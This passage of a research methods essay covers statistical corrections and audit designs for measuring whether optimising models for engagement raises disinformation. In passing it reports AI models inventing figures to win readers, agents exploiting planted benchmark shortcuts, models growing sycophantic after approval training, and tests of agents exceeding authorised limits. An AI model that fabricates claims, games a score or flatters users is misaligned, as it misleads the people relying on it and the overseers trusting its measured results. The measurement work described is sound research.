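The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common harmful posts are. If 30 of the 1,000 posts were harmful and the grader's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 53 posts, 24 of them correctly. The share would rise from 21% to 45%. Labels from early posts sampled by the grader's verdict therefore don't apply to the late ones, even if the grader behaves the same way.

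### Correcting the measured rate

The older of the two main corrections comes from medicine, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed it in 1978 for screening tests. It solves the equation for the measured harm rate, *m*, to recover the true rate:

*h* = (*m* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

In the example, *m* is 3.77%, so *h* = (0.0377 − 0.03) / 0.77 = 1%, which is correct.

The correction is fragile when harm is rare, because it subtracts one small number from another of nearly the same size. If the audit had found a false-positive rate of 2%, the corrected harm rate would be 2.3%, and at 4% it would be negative. To measure a false-positive rate of 3% to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 1,100 harmless posts, more than El and Zou's whole test set.

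Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval for this correction that includes the uncertainty in the human labels. In one example, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity marks 30% of outputs as correct, and about 200 labels produce an interval 10 percentage points wide. That may be good enough for a benchmark score, but it is too wide to detect a three-point trend in harm. They also suggest first labelling about ten correct and ten incorrect outputs, then spending the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. If *h* is the harm rate, their formula weights uncertainty about the grader's error rate by (1 − *h*)² for harmless posts and *h*² for harmful ones. At a harm rate of 2%, those weights are 0.96 and 0.0004, so nearly all the labels should go to harmless posts.

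*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within authorised limits. Because its grader flags too many violations, the paper reports the corrected rate beside the uncorrected one, as a sensitivity analysis. It also limits the corrected rate to between 0 and 1. This prevents impossible values, but a corrected rate of exactly zero may then mean only that the audit's estimates were inconsistent with the measured rate.

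Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't require separate estimates of the grader's error rates. It has four steps:

1. The grader labels every post.
2. People label a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. Researchers calculate how far the grader's harm rate in that sample exceeds the human one.
4. They subtract the excess from the grader's harm rate on the remaining posts.

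Suppose people read 200 of 1,000 posts and find 8 harmful (4%), while the grader flags 12 of the same 200 (6%), including 7 of those 8. The grader therefore overstates the rate by 2 percentage points. It flags 5% of the other 800 posts, and subtracting those 2 points gives a corrected rate of 3%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the grader counts:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate elsewhere − grader's rate in the sample)

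With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. Researchers choose the λ that gives the least uncertainty, which in this example is about 0.46:

| Method | Estimated harm rate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.0% | ±2.7 points |
| PPI | 3.0% | ±2.8 points |
| PPI++ | 3.5% | ±2.1 points |

Ordinary PPI does no better here than using the human labels alone, because the grader's five false alarms and one miss add as much noise as its other verdicts remove. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has less variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. They also show that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ matches the most precise estimator possible under their assumptions.

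Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it stays unbiased when the labelled outputs differ from the rest, whereas PPI may not. Their argument requires the grader's verdicts to depend only on whether an output is correct. A change in the outputs' style during training can break that condition, so the start and end of training each need their own labels.

Even with separate labels for each model, estimates can be badly wrong when the grader is very poor. In Fiedler's biology case, one model's true lead over the other was 4.8 points. With separate labels and Mistral Large as the grader, the Rogan-Gladen interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but put the lead at about 15 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model, and the difference in that figure between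 the models. If the figure is close to zero for either model, or the difference is large, researchers should weaken the claim.

### Why good agreement is not enough

Many studies report how well a grader agrees with people and then analyse the raw grades. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows how this can go wrong, using 860 student essays on four topics. Scores from trained raters showed no significant difference between the topics (*p* = 0.47). A panel of six models from six providers agreed respectably with the raters on a random sample of 30 essays per topic (kappa 0.66), but its raw scores showed a highly significant difference (*p* = 0.00019) because it overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and slightly underrated another. After a PPI correction, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31).

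The start and end of optimisation are like two of those topics, so overall agreement can be good even when the trend is false. The same can happen with yes-or-no labels. In one of Arawjo's simulated cases, a grader with a kappa of 0.81 produced a false finding about 37% of the time.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and refuses to calculate corrected statistics from fewer than 15. Rare harms need far more labels, because at a harm rate of 2%, more than half of random samples of 30 posts would contain no harmful post.

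### Reworking the check in *Moloch's Bargain*

El and Zou labelled 10 positive and 10 negative examples for each of their five probes. For social-media disinformation, they report 9 true positives, 1 false positive, 1 false negative and 9 true negatives, and an F1 score of 0.90.

It isn't clear whether "positive" refers to the probe's verdict or to the human label. The description suggests that examples were drawn by verdict and then labelled. But for every probe, the true positives and false negatives in the table add up to 10, as they would if examples had been drawn by true status. Mislabelled columns could also explain this. The disinformation counts are symmetrical, so mislabelling wouldn't change them. Both readings are worth working through.

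If they drew by verdict, 90% of flags are right and 10% of non-flags are wrong. The true rate is then 0.9*m* + 0.1(1 − *m*):

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, text feedback | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% |
| Corrected, drawn by verdict | 11.3% | 13.8% | 22% |
| Corrected, drawn by true status | −10.4% | −6.5% | meaningless |

On the first reading, the absolute rise is 2.5 points, not far below the measured 3.1. The relative rise is much smaller than measured because the corrected starting rate is much higher. That starting rate depends almost entirely on one post, the single miss among ten unflagged examples, which counts for about 100 of the 1,007 posts that gpt-4o passed.

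If the audit sampled posts by their true status, its estimate of specificity is 90%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction gives rates below zero, which are impossible. A grader with a false-positive rate of 10% would flag about 10% of posts even if none were harmful, but gpt-4o flagged only 1.66% of untrained Qwen's posts. Its specificity on those posts must therefore have been at least about 98.3%. At 98.3%, a sample of ten harmless posts would still include a false alarm about 15% of the time, so the one in the audit may be due to chance.

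One error in ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45% for the error rate. Suppose that El and Zou sampled flagged and unflagged outputs separately, and that 90% of flagged outputs are disinformation. If 0.3% of unflagged outputs are also disinformation, the overall rate rose from about 1.7% to 4.5%, an increase of roughly 160%. If 45% are, it rose from about 45% to 47%, an increase of 3%. Both calculations assume that the grader's verdicts were equally reliable before and after training, which can't be tested with 20 labels.

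The sample is too small to confirm, correct or refute the published trend. The most useful next step is to read all 66 or so of the posts that gpt-4o flagged, from untrained Qwen and from Qwen after text feedback, beside their articles. One person could do this in a day, and it would show how many of the 32 extra flags are real.

### A sample large enough to test the trend

People also need to read unflagged posts to find harm that the grader missed. How many they need to read depends on how many misses would overturn the conclusion. If they confirm every flag, the early batch would need to contain at least 32 more missed harmful posts than the late batch to cancel the 32-post rise.

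If people read a random sample of unflagged posts and find no misses, the true share of misses is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 divided by the sample size. This rule of thumb is too loose for very small samples, so the first row below uses the exact formula:

| Unflagged posts read at each end | Upper limit if none is harmful | Missed posts this allows per batch | Total read, with the 66 flags |
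|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 260 | 86 |
| 100 | 3% | about 30 | 266 |
| 300 | 1% | about 10 | 666 |

If people read ten posts, the size of El and Zou's sample, and find no misses, the grader could still have missed far more harmful posts than the whole measured rise. Reading 100 is barely enough to rule out missed harm as large as the rise, and reading 300 does so with a comfortable margin. If people found 3 misses among the 300, the best estimate would be about 10 missed posts in the whole batch, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 29.

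One person reading 666 posts at two minutes each would need about 22 hours. A program could shorten the job for El and Zou's disinformation probe by setting aside all posts that make no quantitative claim, since these can't contain an invented figure. The program would have to recognise words such as "dozens" and "doubled" as well as digits.

Researchers could instead ignore the verdicts and read posts at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, they would need about 500 posts from each end. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for how far a grader can reduce that number. Let *n*\* be the number of labels needed without a grader, *N* the number of posts graded, and ρ the correlation between the grader's verdicts and human labels. Rearranged, the formula for the number of human labels is

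*n* = *N*(1 − ρ²) / (*N*/*n*\* − ρ²)

The grader in the PPI example has a ρ² of about 0.49. With *n*\* = 500 and *N* = 1,024, people would need to read about 335 posts from each end. Grading more posts would reduce that number, but never below *n*\*(1 − ρ²), which is 255 here. Researchers must estimate ρ² from a pilot, and if the pilot overestimates it, the audit will be too small.

### Choosing the posts and hiding the verdicts

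A good audit covers posts that the grader flagged, posts it passed and posts on which two graders disagree. Disputed posts deserve extra attention because errors are common among them. Reading a larger share of them distorts the estimated overall rate unless the researchers weight each label by the inverse of its post's chance of being sampled.

Suppose that two harm graders both flag 30 of 1,024 late posts, disagree on 40 and both pass 954. People read all of the first two groups and a random 300 of the third. They find 27, 18 and 3 harmful posts in the three groups, respectively. Each post read from the third group stands for 954/300 = 3.18 posts, so the estimated total is 27 + 18 + 9.5 = 54.5, or 5.3% of the batch. Without weights, the estimate would be 48 harmful posts out of 370, or 13%.

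*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses this method to check a model that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. Its audit oversamples reports to which the model assigns a probability between 0.30 and 0.95, then weights the sample to represent the full set. Kim also considers sampling more heavily where a grader predicts human labels poorly. In Kim's analysis, this saved at most 12.9% over uniform sampling, so a complicated design isn't always worthwhile.

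The readers shouldn't know the grader's verdict or which version of the author wrote a post. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), people checked ten cases for each of three graders (four judged positive, three negative and three borderline) without seeing the verdict or the name of the model under test. The study weights the results by group size and notes that ten cases per grader can reveal a badly calibrated grader but can't set a tight limit on its errors.

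Readers in an optimisation experiment can never be fully blinded, because they may soon notice that some posts are lists and others are not. Mixing early and late posts in random order still helps, since readers who become stricter over the day will then be stricter on both. Using the same articles for both batches also helps, so that a few unusually difficult stories don't fall into only one.

If researchers use human labels to improve the grader's prompt, they need a fresh set for the audit. Otherwise the grader will look better on the audited posts than on the rest. Arawjo also asks researchers to publish the grader's exact version and prompt, how they drew the sample, and how well the human raters agreed.

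### What a disagreement audit can estimate

When time is short, researchers may read only the posts on which two graders disagree, which can show which grader makes fewer errors. Where the graders give the same yes-or-no label, both are right or both are wrong, so those posts add equally to each grader's errors. If the graders disagree on 40 posts and people side with the first on 30 of them, the first makes 20 fewer errors than the second. But reading only the disagreements can't show how many errors the graders share, which could be 5 or 200.

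In a related audit, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave AI agents data-science tasks with planted shortcuts that inflate the visible score, and had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 decide whether each of 1,258 runs had exploited one. The two graders agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled 31 runs without seeing the graders' verdicts. This sample focused on difficult cases, especially those where the graders disagreed. Once runs that a person or a grader had marked unclear were excluded, each grader matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases.

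The 76% figure applies only to the audited runs, which were probably harder than most of the 1,258. Prasad and colleagues call the check a targeted disagreement audit, not an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Judged by the human labels, the graders do share some mistakes, since people contradicted them on 5 of the 23 cases where they agreed with each other.

Those counts also imply that only two of the 25 usable cases were outright disagreements, and that each grader was right about one. The audit therefore gives almost no information about which grader to trust when they differ. Sampling at random from both the disagreements and the agreed cases, and recording the chance of selection for each group, would have answered that question and given an overall error rate.

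### When the readers are wrong

Lee and colleagues' correction treats the human labels as the truth once an agreed procedure has settled any disputes. Raters can disagree a great deal. Awuni and colleagues asked three language-technology researchers to choose the better of two answers, and excluded one of them under quality rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 of 400 pairs (kappa 0.482). Keeping only the agreed pairs, as many studies do, gives cleaner labels but leaves out many of the hardest cases.

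Researchers can handle disagreement between readers by calculating the harm trend separately from each reader's labels. A strict reader may put the harm rate at 8% and a lenient one at 4%, and both may still find that it doubled.

Small human error rates matter most among the unflagged posts. If a reader wrongly marks 1% of harmless posts as harmful, 300 unflagged posts will yield about three false misses, which become ten after weighting. A second reader should therefore check every apparent miss, mixed with posts that the first reader marked harmless so that the second reader can't tell which verdict each post received.

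Researchers also need to settle disputes before they see the grader's verdict. In the overeagerness audit, people and one grader agreed on only 7 of 10 cases, and the study attributes the disagreement to a human misreading of the rubric. That may well be right, but if researchers re-examine human labels only when they contradict the grader, they will miss the mistakes that count in its favour.

Optimised text might mislead people in the same way it misleads graders. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually rewards a model for text that people are predicted to approve of. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers they accepted (the false-positive rate) rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages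 and by 18.3% on programming problems, while the models became no better at the tasks.

That evidence is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They corrected and re-ran one experiment and found no support for the original claim, though the effect could still exist in other settings. Their blog post also notes that the reward in the programming task came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which does not measure human approval.

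Other evidence is more reassuring. Pan and colleagues' human raters did not overrate the essays that GPT-3.5 had overrated, and the style changes in *Know Thy Judge* barely affected human labels. However, neither experiment optimised text against its human judges. Training an author on real clicks would come closer to doing that.

Researchers can test the readers in the same way as the harm graders, by altering a figure in some early and late posts. If readers catch 95% of the altered early posts but only 80% of the altered late ones, their labels understate the rise in harm. Giving readers more time and placing the article beside each post may close the gap.

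## Do engagement gains hold for another simulated audience or for real people?

Human labels can show that an author model's posts became less truthful, but they can't show that the posts became more engaging to anyone except the simulated readers. Whether a company or a campaign would face the same trade-off between engagement and truth depends on how other audiences choose.

### Re-scoring the posts or repeating the optimisation

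As with any judge swap, researchers can either have a new audience model re-score the finished posts, by choosing between the early and late post about each article, or repeat the whole optimisation with that model.

Re-scoring tests whether the engagement gain transfers, and it takes little compute. For one of El and Zou's trained author models, having twenty readers judge 1,024 pairs would take 20,480 short responses, or twice that if each pair appears in both orders. If each article counts as one contest, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the test would detect a gain as large as Qwen's 7.5 points but could easily miss one like Llama's 2.4.

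Re-scoring the posts with another audience can't test the pressure toward harm, because the posts contain the same invented figures whoever reads them. Researchers have to repeat the optimisation with the new audience and measure the harm in the new posts to learn whether that audience would also lead the author to invent figures.

Testing trained posts on new readers can give a different answer from training an author on those readers' choices. Suppose the readers simulated by gpt-4o-mini reward Ellery posts with lively openings and dense figures, while the new readers reward only the openings. The trained posts would win with both audiences, so the gain would transfer. But an author trained on the new readers' choices would learn to write lively openings and would not be rewarded for adding figures, true or false.

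A partial check takes far fewer resources than a new training run. Researchers can take the training articles for which only one of the author's two posts contains an invented figure, and have the new readers choose between the two posts. If the readers pick the false post much more than half the time, training on their choices would push an author towards inventing figures. If the true rate of posts with an invented figure is 2.2%, only about 44 of 1,024 pairs would qualify, and the margin of error would be about 15 points, so the author would have to write many extra pairs. The check also misses indirect pressure, such as a general preference among readers for figures, which leads the author to use more of them and get more wrong.

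### Why new personas are a weak swap

El and Zou repeated the optimisation with new character descriptions, but gpt-4o-mini still played every reader. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, give reasons to think that new descriptions change less than they seem to. They simulated a social network in which 20 to 40 AI agents posted and commented over 100 rounds. Each agent combined one of five base models, each from a different developer, with a persona taken from Moltbook, a real social platform for AI agents. Across 214 simulations, they rotated the personas among the models so that different models played the same persona.

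The table shows how much of the variation in comments per post each factor explains:

| Base models in the network | Author's base model | Author's persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

On data held back from the fit, the base model and the persona each explained about 7% of the variation in comments in two-model networks. In four-model networks, the base model explained 32%, while the persona predicted comments worse than a simple average would. The four-model runs left out one of the five models and used only two draws of personas, so the number of models may not be the only reason the base model explained more.

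These percentages describe the agent that writes a post, not the agents that react to it, so they are only indirect evidence about audiences. The agents' wording is slightly more relevant because it includes their comments on other agents' posts. From the wording alone, a classifier identified the base model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. The personas clearly had some effect, since guessing among all 43 would be right only 2.3% of the time. But a model given a new persona still writes recognisably like itself, and it may well keep many of its preferences too.

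*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with gpt-4o-mini itself. Giving its agents richer personas barely changed the variety of wording in their posts, whereas switching to gpt-4o increased it a lot. The richer personas did widen the range of opinions. A persona swap is therefore a weak test of whether results hold for another audience, but it still tests something, which fits El and Zou's finding that some harm trends shrank when the personas changed.

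Changing the model that simulates the audience can have a large effect on results. In simulated customer-service tasks, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the same GPT-4o agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between customers played by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, two models from the same family.

Roytburg and Ippolito also report which models comment on which. The table covers the three-model networks and shows how far the number of comments was above or below what random mixing would produce:

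| Commenting model | On gpt-oss posts | On Qwen posts | On GLM-4 posts | On Magistral posts | On Gemma posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | +59% | −6% | −31% | −34% | −37% |
| Qwen | +38% | +16% | −23% | −32% | −22% |
| GLM-4 | +46% | +5% | −9% | −27% | −23% |
| Magistral | +67% | +10% | −13% | −17% | −24% |
| Gemma | +40% | +18% | −10% | −8% | −11% |

All five audiences favoured posts by gpt-oss most and posts by Qwen second, but differed on the rest. If optimisation moved an author towards gpt-oss's style, any of these audiences would probably show the gain too. Their agreement might reflect a preference that language models share but people don't. For instance, gpt-oss writes longer posts, and adjusting for length cut its advantage in the four-model networks by about half. The simulations included no human readers, so they can't show whether people would favour the same posts.

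The study also shows how strongly engagement depends on the platform. Roytburg and Ippolito normally limited each model's share of posts. When they removed the limit, GLM-4 wrote at least 74% of the posts, and in one three-model network, comments on gpt-oss's posts went from 27% above the random level to 52% below it. A contest between two posts, like El and Zou's, leaves out this competition for space.

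### How well do simulated audiences match people?

Even a swap between unrelated audience models can miss a fault that both share. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* had a model take over the customer's side of real sales chats from a Chinese matchmaking service, then compared its next message with what the customer had written. Another model rated both messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding). On average, the simulated replies scored 0.09 higher than the real ones for customers who later paid, and 0.40 higher for those who never paid.

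The difference between the two groups was 0.38 standard deviations, or 0.41 when DeepSeek played the customer instead. The second simulator would have seemed to confirm the first, although both overrated the interest of people who were going to leave. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient cut the average bias to about a fifth of its original size but left the difference at 0.34, because the simulator now underrated the real buyers. El and Zou's simulated readers can't leave, because they have to pick one of two posts.

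Simulators do better at overall comparisons. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four models without knowing which was which, then had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. GPT-4o recovered the overall ranking of the models. But it predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow, and the order in which the models appeared influenced it more than it influenced people.

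This is fairly reassuring for a reported engagement gain, which compares an early author with a late one overall, but less so for training, which uses the verdict on each pair of posts. Averaging over twenty simulated readers can cancel out random errors, but any error they share will affect what the author learns.

A more capable model is not necessarily a more realistic audience. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks and scored their resemblance to people from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. GPT-4o scored 71.2, slightly below the smaller gpt-4o-mini at 72.1. Simulated users were also too cooperative and rated the service too favourably. However, the people in this study were acting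 out assigned goals, so it didn't test how simulators compare with customers who are free to lose interest.

### When persuasion of real people costs accuracy

The strongest evidence of a trade-off with a real audience comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that tried to change their minds. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

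In one part of the study, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. An author model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect to new human participants. The reward model was the training grader, and these participants were the held-out audience.

To measure accuracy, GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100, and any claim rated above 50 counted as accurate. The table gives changes in percentage points:

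| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (Llama authors) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (Llama authors) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| March 2025 release of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Told to use invented information, not just information (Llama author) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

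The reward-model result most closely matches El and Zou's claim, because the researchers optimised only for the audience's reaction, and accuracy fell. The two GPT-4o releases differ in ways known only to OpenAI, so the larger difference between their results is weaker evidence about the cause.

Other results show that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Fine-tuning improved accuracy without reducing persuasion. Among models that received the same conversational training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate.

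The reward model probably increased persuasion by increasing the number of claims. It added about one claim per conversation, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or roughly six or seven inaccurate claims. The averages across the study were 5.6 claims and 16.0%, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

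Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims are a by-product of this density and don't themselves persuade. Telling a model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive, and conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. The fabrication test is weak, however, because the instruction made only 2.5% more of the claims inaccurate. If the false claims are a by-product of density, Qwen's extra wrong figures could have arisen in the same way.

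To check the accuracy measure, two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with the fact-checking model's at 0.84. All of those messages came from the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, before any optimisation for persuasion, so the check doesn't show whether the fact-checking model is equally reliable on optimised replies. The reward model was also a version of GPT-4o. If the replies it selected tend to look convincing to other versions of GPT-4o, the real loss of accuracy could be larger than 2.22 points, though the fact-checking model's access to web sources makes this less likely.

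### Clicks and approval from real people

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* reports a Meta trial that is much closer to commercial practice but did not measure whether the ads were truthful. The training grader was a reward model that learned from past ads with the same image but different text, with the version that got more clicks treated as better. For ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either the ad-writing model trained with this grader or the earlier imitation model.

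Click-through rose from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7% (95% interval about 0.7% to 13%). Better text may not explain all of the increase, because advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, and Facebook's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often.

The trial shows that optimising against a model of people's clicks can win more real clicks. Its reported outcomes cover clicks, views and the number of ads, so it doesn't show whether the ads became less accurate. Advertisers also had to approve each text before it ran, which may have removed some false claims. El and Zou's sales test, where people favoured the trained model in 520 of 925 comparisons, didn't measure accuracy either. *PushGen* gives more direct evidence that accuracy can suffer, as it warns about notifications that no longer match their videos.

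Kirk and colleagues did find a side effect of training on real people's approval. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of El and Zou's two author models, on ratings from an earlier study, and participants preferred the result to the original model. The fine-tuned model had also become more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The participants had all contributed ratings to the earlier study two years before, so they weren't a fully independent audience. The harm is also of a different kind, because a model can flatter people without telling them anything false about the world.

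### How far do these results apply to likes?

None of these experiments optimised an author for likes from real readers and then checked its posts for falsehoods. The outcomes they used differ from likes in ways that could change how much an author gains from falsehoods.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much paid participants changed their opinions after conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. People often like posts they already agree with, so a post can get likes without persuading anyone. A short post also can't fit 22 claims. In the same study, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A trade-off that depends on including a lot of information could therefore be smaller on social media.

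Curiosity about what comes next leads people to click, so an ad or headline can gain clicks by withholding facts as well as by inventing them. People click before they know whether the promise was true, and Meta uses clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily. Choosing between two product descriptions is different because the participant must favour one and spends no money. On a social feed, engagement can also come from disapproval, as some people reply to a post because they know it is wrong.

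### When AI agents are the audience

One reply to these doubts is that the real audience may be a language model. Roytburg and Ippolito argue that as people hand over their online activity to AI assistants, how models engage with one another becomes worth studying for its own sake. If gpt-4o-mini does someone's shopping, the pitch it picks makes a real sale. Its preference for a certain style then affects real sales, so it isn't just a simulation error.

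This is a good reply to the objection that simulated readers don't resemble people, but it makes the choice of base model more important. Assistants run on many different models, and users often switch between them. An engagement gain measured with gpt-4o-mini would need re-scoring with the models people use. Assistants may also be able to open the product page and compare it with the pitch, whereas El and Zou's simulated customers saw only the pitches.

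An assistant also chooses on someone else's behalf. If an assistant buys El and Zou's watch case because of the invented claim that it is silicone, and a case made of a different material arrives, the seller has made a real sale by exploiting the assistant's error, and the assistant's owner has paid for the wrong case. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to check whether the purchases met the owners' needs, which they can't learn from the assistants' choices.

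## How should the swaps be combined, and what does each pattern of results mean?

Each control removes some explanations for a rise in measured harm and leaves others standing. Researchers can test most of them in one experiment by crossing the factors, which means running every combination of author model and engagement grader and giving all the posts to every harm grader. Lyu and colleagues used a design of this kind for maths, crossing four training graders with two levels of difficulty and three seeds. (A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so runs that differ only in their seed differ only by luck.)

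### A crossed design for social-media posts

The design below extends El and Zou's social-media experiment:

| Factor | Settings | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Author model | Qwen and Llama | Whether the harm trend depends on the model being optimised |
| Who picks the winning posts | OpenAI readers, Google readers or coin flips, in separate runs | Whether an audience's preferences cause the harm |
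| Seed | Three per combination | Luck in writing and training |
| Harm grader | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, each grading every post | Whether the measured trend depends on the grader |

This makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 training runs. Both sets of simulated readers use the same character sketches, so only the model behind them differs. Each set also judges the posts from the other set's runs, which shows whether an engagement gain transfers.

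The coin-flip runs are the control. Training a model on its own posts may change its writing even if nobody prefers the winners, and El and Zou's comparison of trained and untrained authors can't separate that change from the audience's influence. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) include missing controls in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, and advise that a control should match the real treatment in everything except the factor under study. In Wang and colleagues' self-praise experiment, the author lost 8.0 points on an instruction-following benchmark, but an author trained without the planted bonus gained 1.6, so the bonus lowered the score by 9.6 points. For text feedback, the coin-flip author should still train on real readers' comments, so that the control includes any imitation of the grader's style.

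Two of the harm graders share a family with an engagement grader, and crossing them measures the effect of that. Suppose the OpenAI harm grader finds a rise of 4 points in runs with OpenAI readers and 3 points in runs with Google readers, while the Google harm grader finds 2 and 3. The average effect of a shared family is

[(4 − 3) + (3 − 2)] / 2 = 1 point

Both harm graders scored both sets of runs, so any real difference in harm between the sets cancels out. Awuni and colleagues used the same logic when they held the candidate fixed and changed the grader. The Anthropic grader is from a different family than all the other models, so its scores don't include a same-family effect.

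### What to drop when money is short

The harm graders should be cut last because they are cheap. Three graders would produce about 74,000 verdicts on 18 batches of trained posts and six of untrained posts, with 1,024 posts in each batch. Han and Kim (2026) spent about $157 on the study in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, which had 50,000 grader responses in its main sample. The simulated readers cost far more, since twenty of them judge every pair and the full design needs almost a million of their responses. Testing the engagement gain on fewer articles saves most of that cost but makes small gains harder to detect.

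To save on training, researchers can first drop the Llama runs with Google readers, which leaves 15 runs. They must then compare the two audiences using only the Qwen runs, because including Llama would make a difference between the authors look like a difference between the audiences. Dropping Llama altogether leaves nine runs, but the result then applies only to Qwen. This is a real loss because El and Zou's two authors moved in opposite directions. If the aim is to find out whether Qwen's published rise is real, though, 18 runs are better used on six seeds for Qwen than on three seeds for each author.

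Researchers shouldn't drop the control or use only one seed. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes an experiment in which training collapsed in 5 of 10 seeds, so a single run would have had about an even chance of missing the collapse.

### Testing whether the graders find the same trend

Let *s* be 0 at the start of optimisation and 1 at the end. The share of posts that harm grader *g* flags is

rate(*g*, *s*) = μ + α(*g*) + β*s* + γ(*g*)*s*

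Here μ is the average starting rate, and α(*g*) is how far grader *g* starts above or below it. β is the average rise across graders, and γ(*g*) is how far grader *g*'s rise is above or below that average. The α values and the γ values each sum to zero. Each grader's measured rise is β + γ(*g*).

The γ terms, called the interaction between grader and stage, are the quantity to test. Graders often differ greatly in leniency, which is captured by α. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that switching the model could change a grader's leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. But a strict grader and a lenient one can still find the same rise. If one grader reacts to the author's new style and the others don't, the difference appears in γ. A mistake that all the graders share appears in β instead, so comparing them won't reveal it.

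*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out a family of statistical models for such questions. To test whether graders favour certain language models, it adds an interaction between the grader and the language model that wrote the text. The same test can be used here by treating the writing model before and after optimisation as two different language models.

To find out whether two graders disagree, researchers have to test the difference between their rises. They often test each rise separately instead, and conclude that the graders disagree if one is statistically significant and the other isn't. Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, shows why this fails. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is significant, and another estimates 10 with the same standard error, which isn't. The difference between the estimates is 15, but its standard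 error is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so chance could easily explain it.

The result can also depend on whether researchers express the change in percentage points or as a ratio. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, describe a trial in which ultrasound scans reduced hip treatment from 97% to 68% in one group of infants and from 32% to 28% in another. The two reductions differed clearly in percentage points (*P* < 0.001), but not as ratios (*P* = 0.14). White and Elbourne recommend choosing the scale before seeing the data. Percentage points suit harm graders better, because false positives distort ratios more.

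When one model's rate rises and another's falls, changing the scale can't remove the difference in direction. After text feedback, Qwen's disinformation rate rose by 3.1 points and Llama's fell by 2.3. The gap of 5.4 points is about four standard errors, so El and Zou's data show a clear interaction between author and stage, at least for the particular models they trained. Each figure comes from one training run, so the gap may still be partly due to the random seed.

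### Resampling articles and seeds

The uncertainty in a harm trend comes from the choice of articles and from luck in training. Researchers can estimate both with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random redraws of the data:

1. Draw articles with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep every post about an article, and every verdict on those posts, together.
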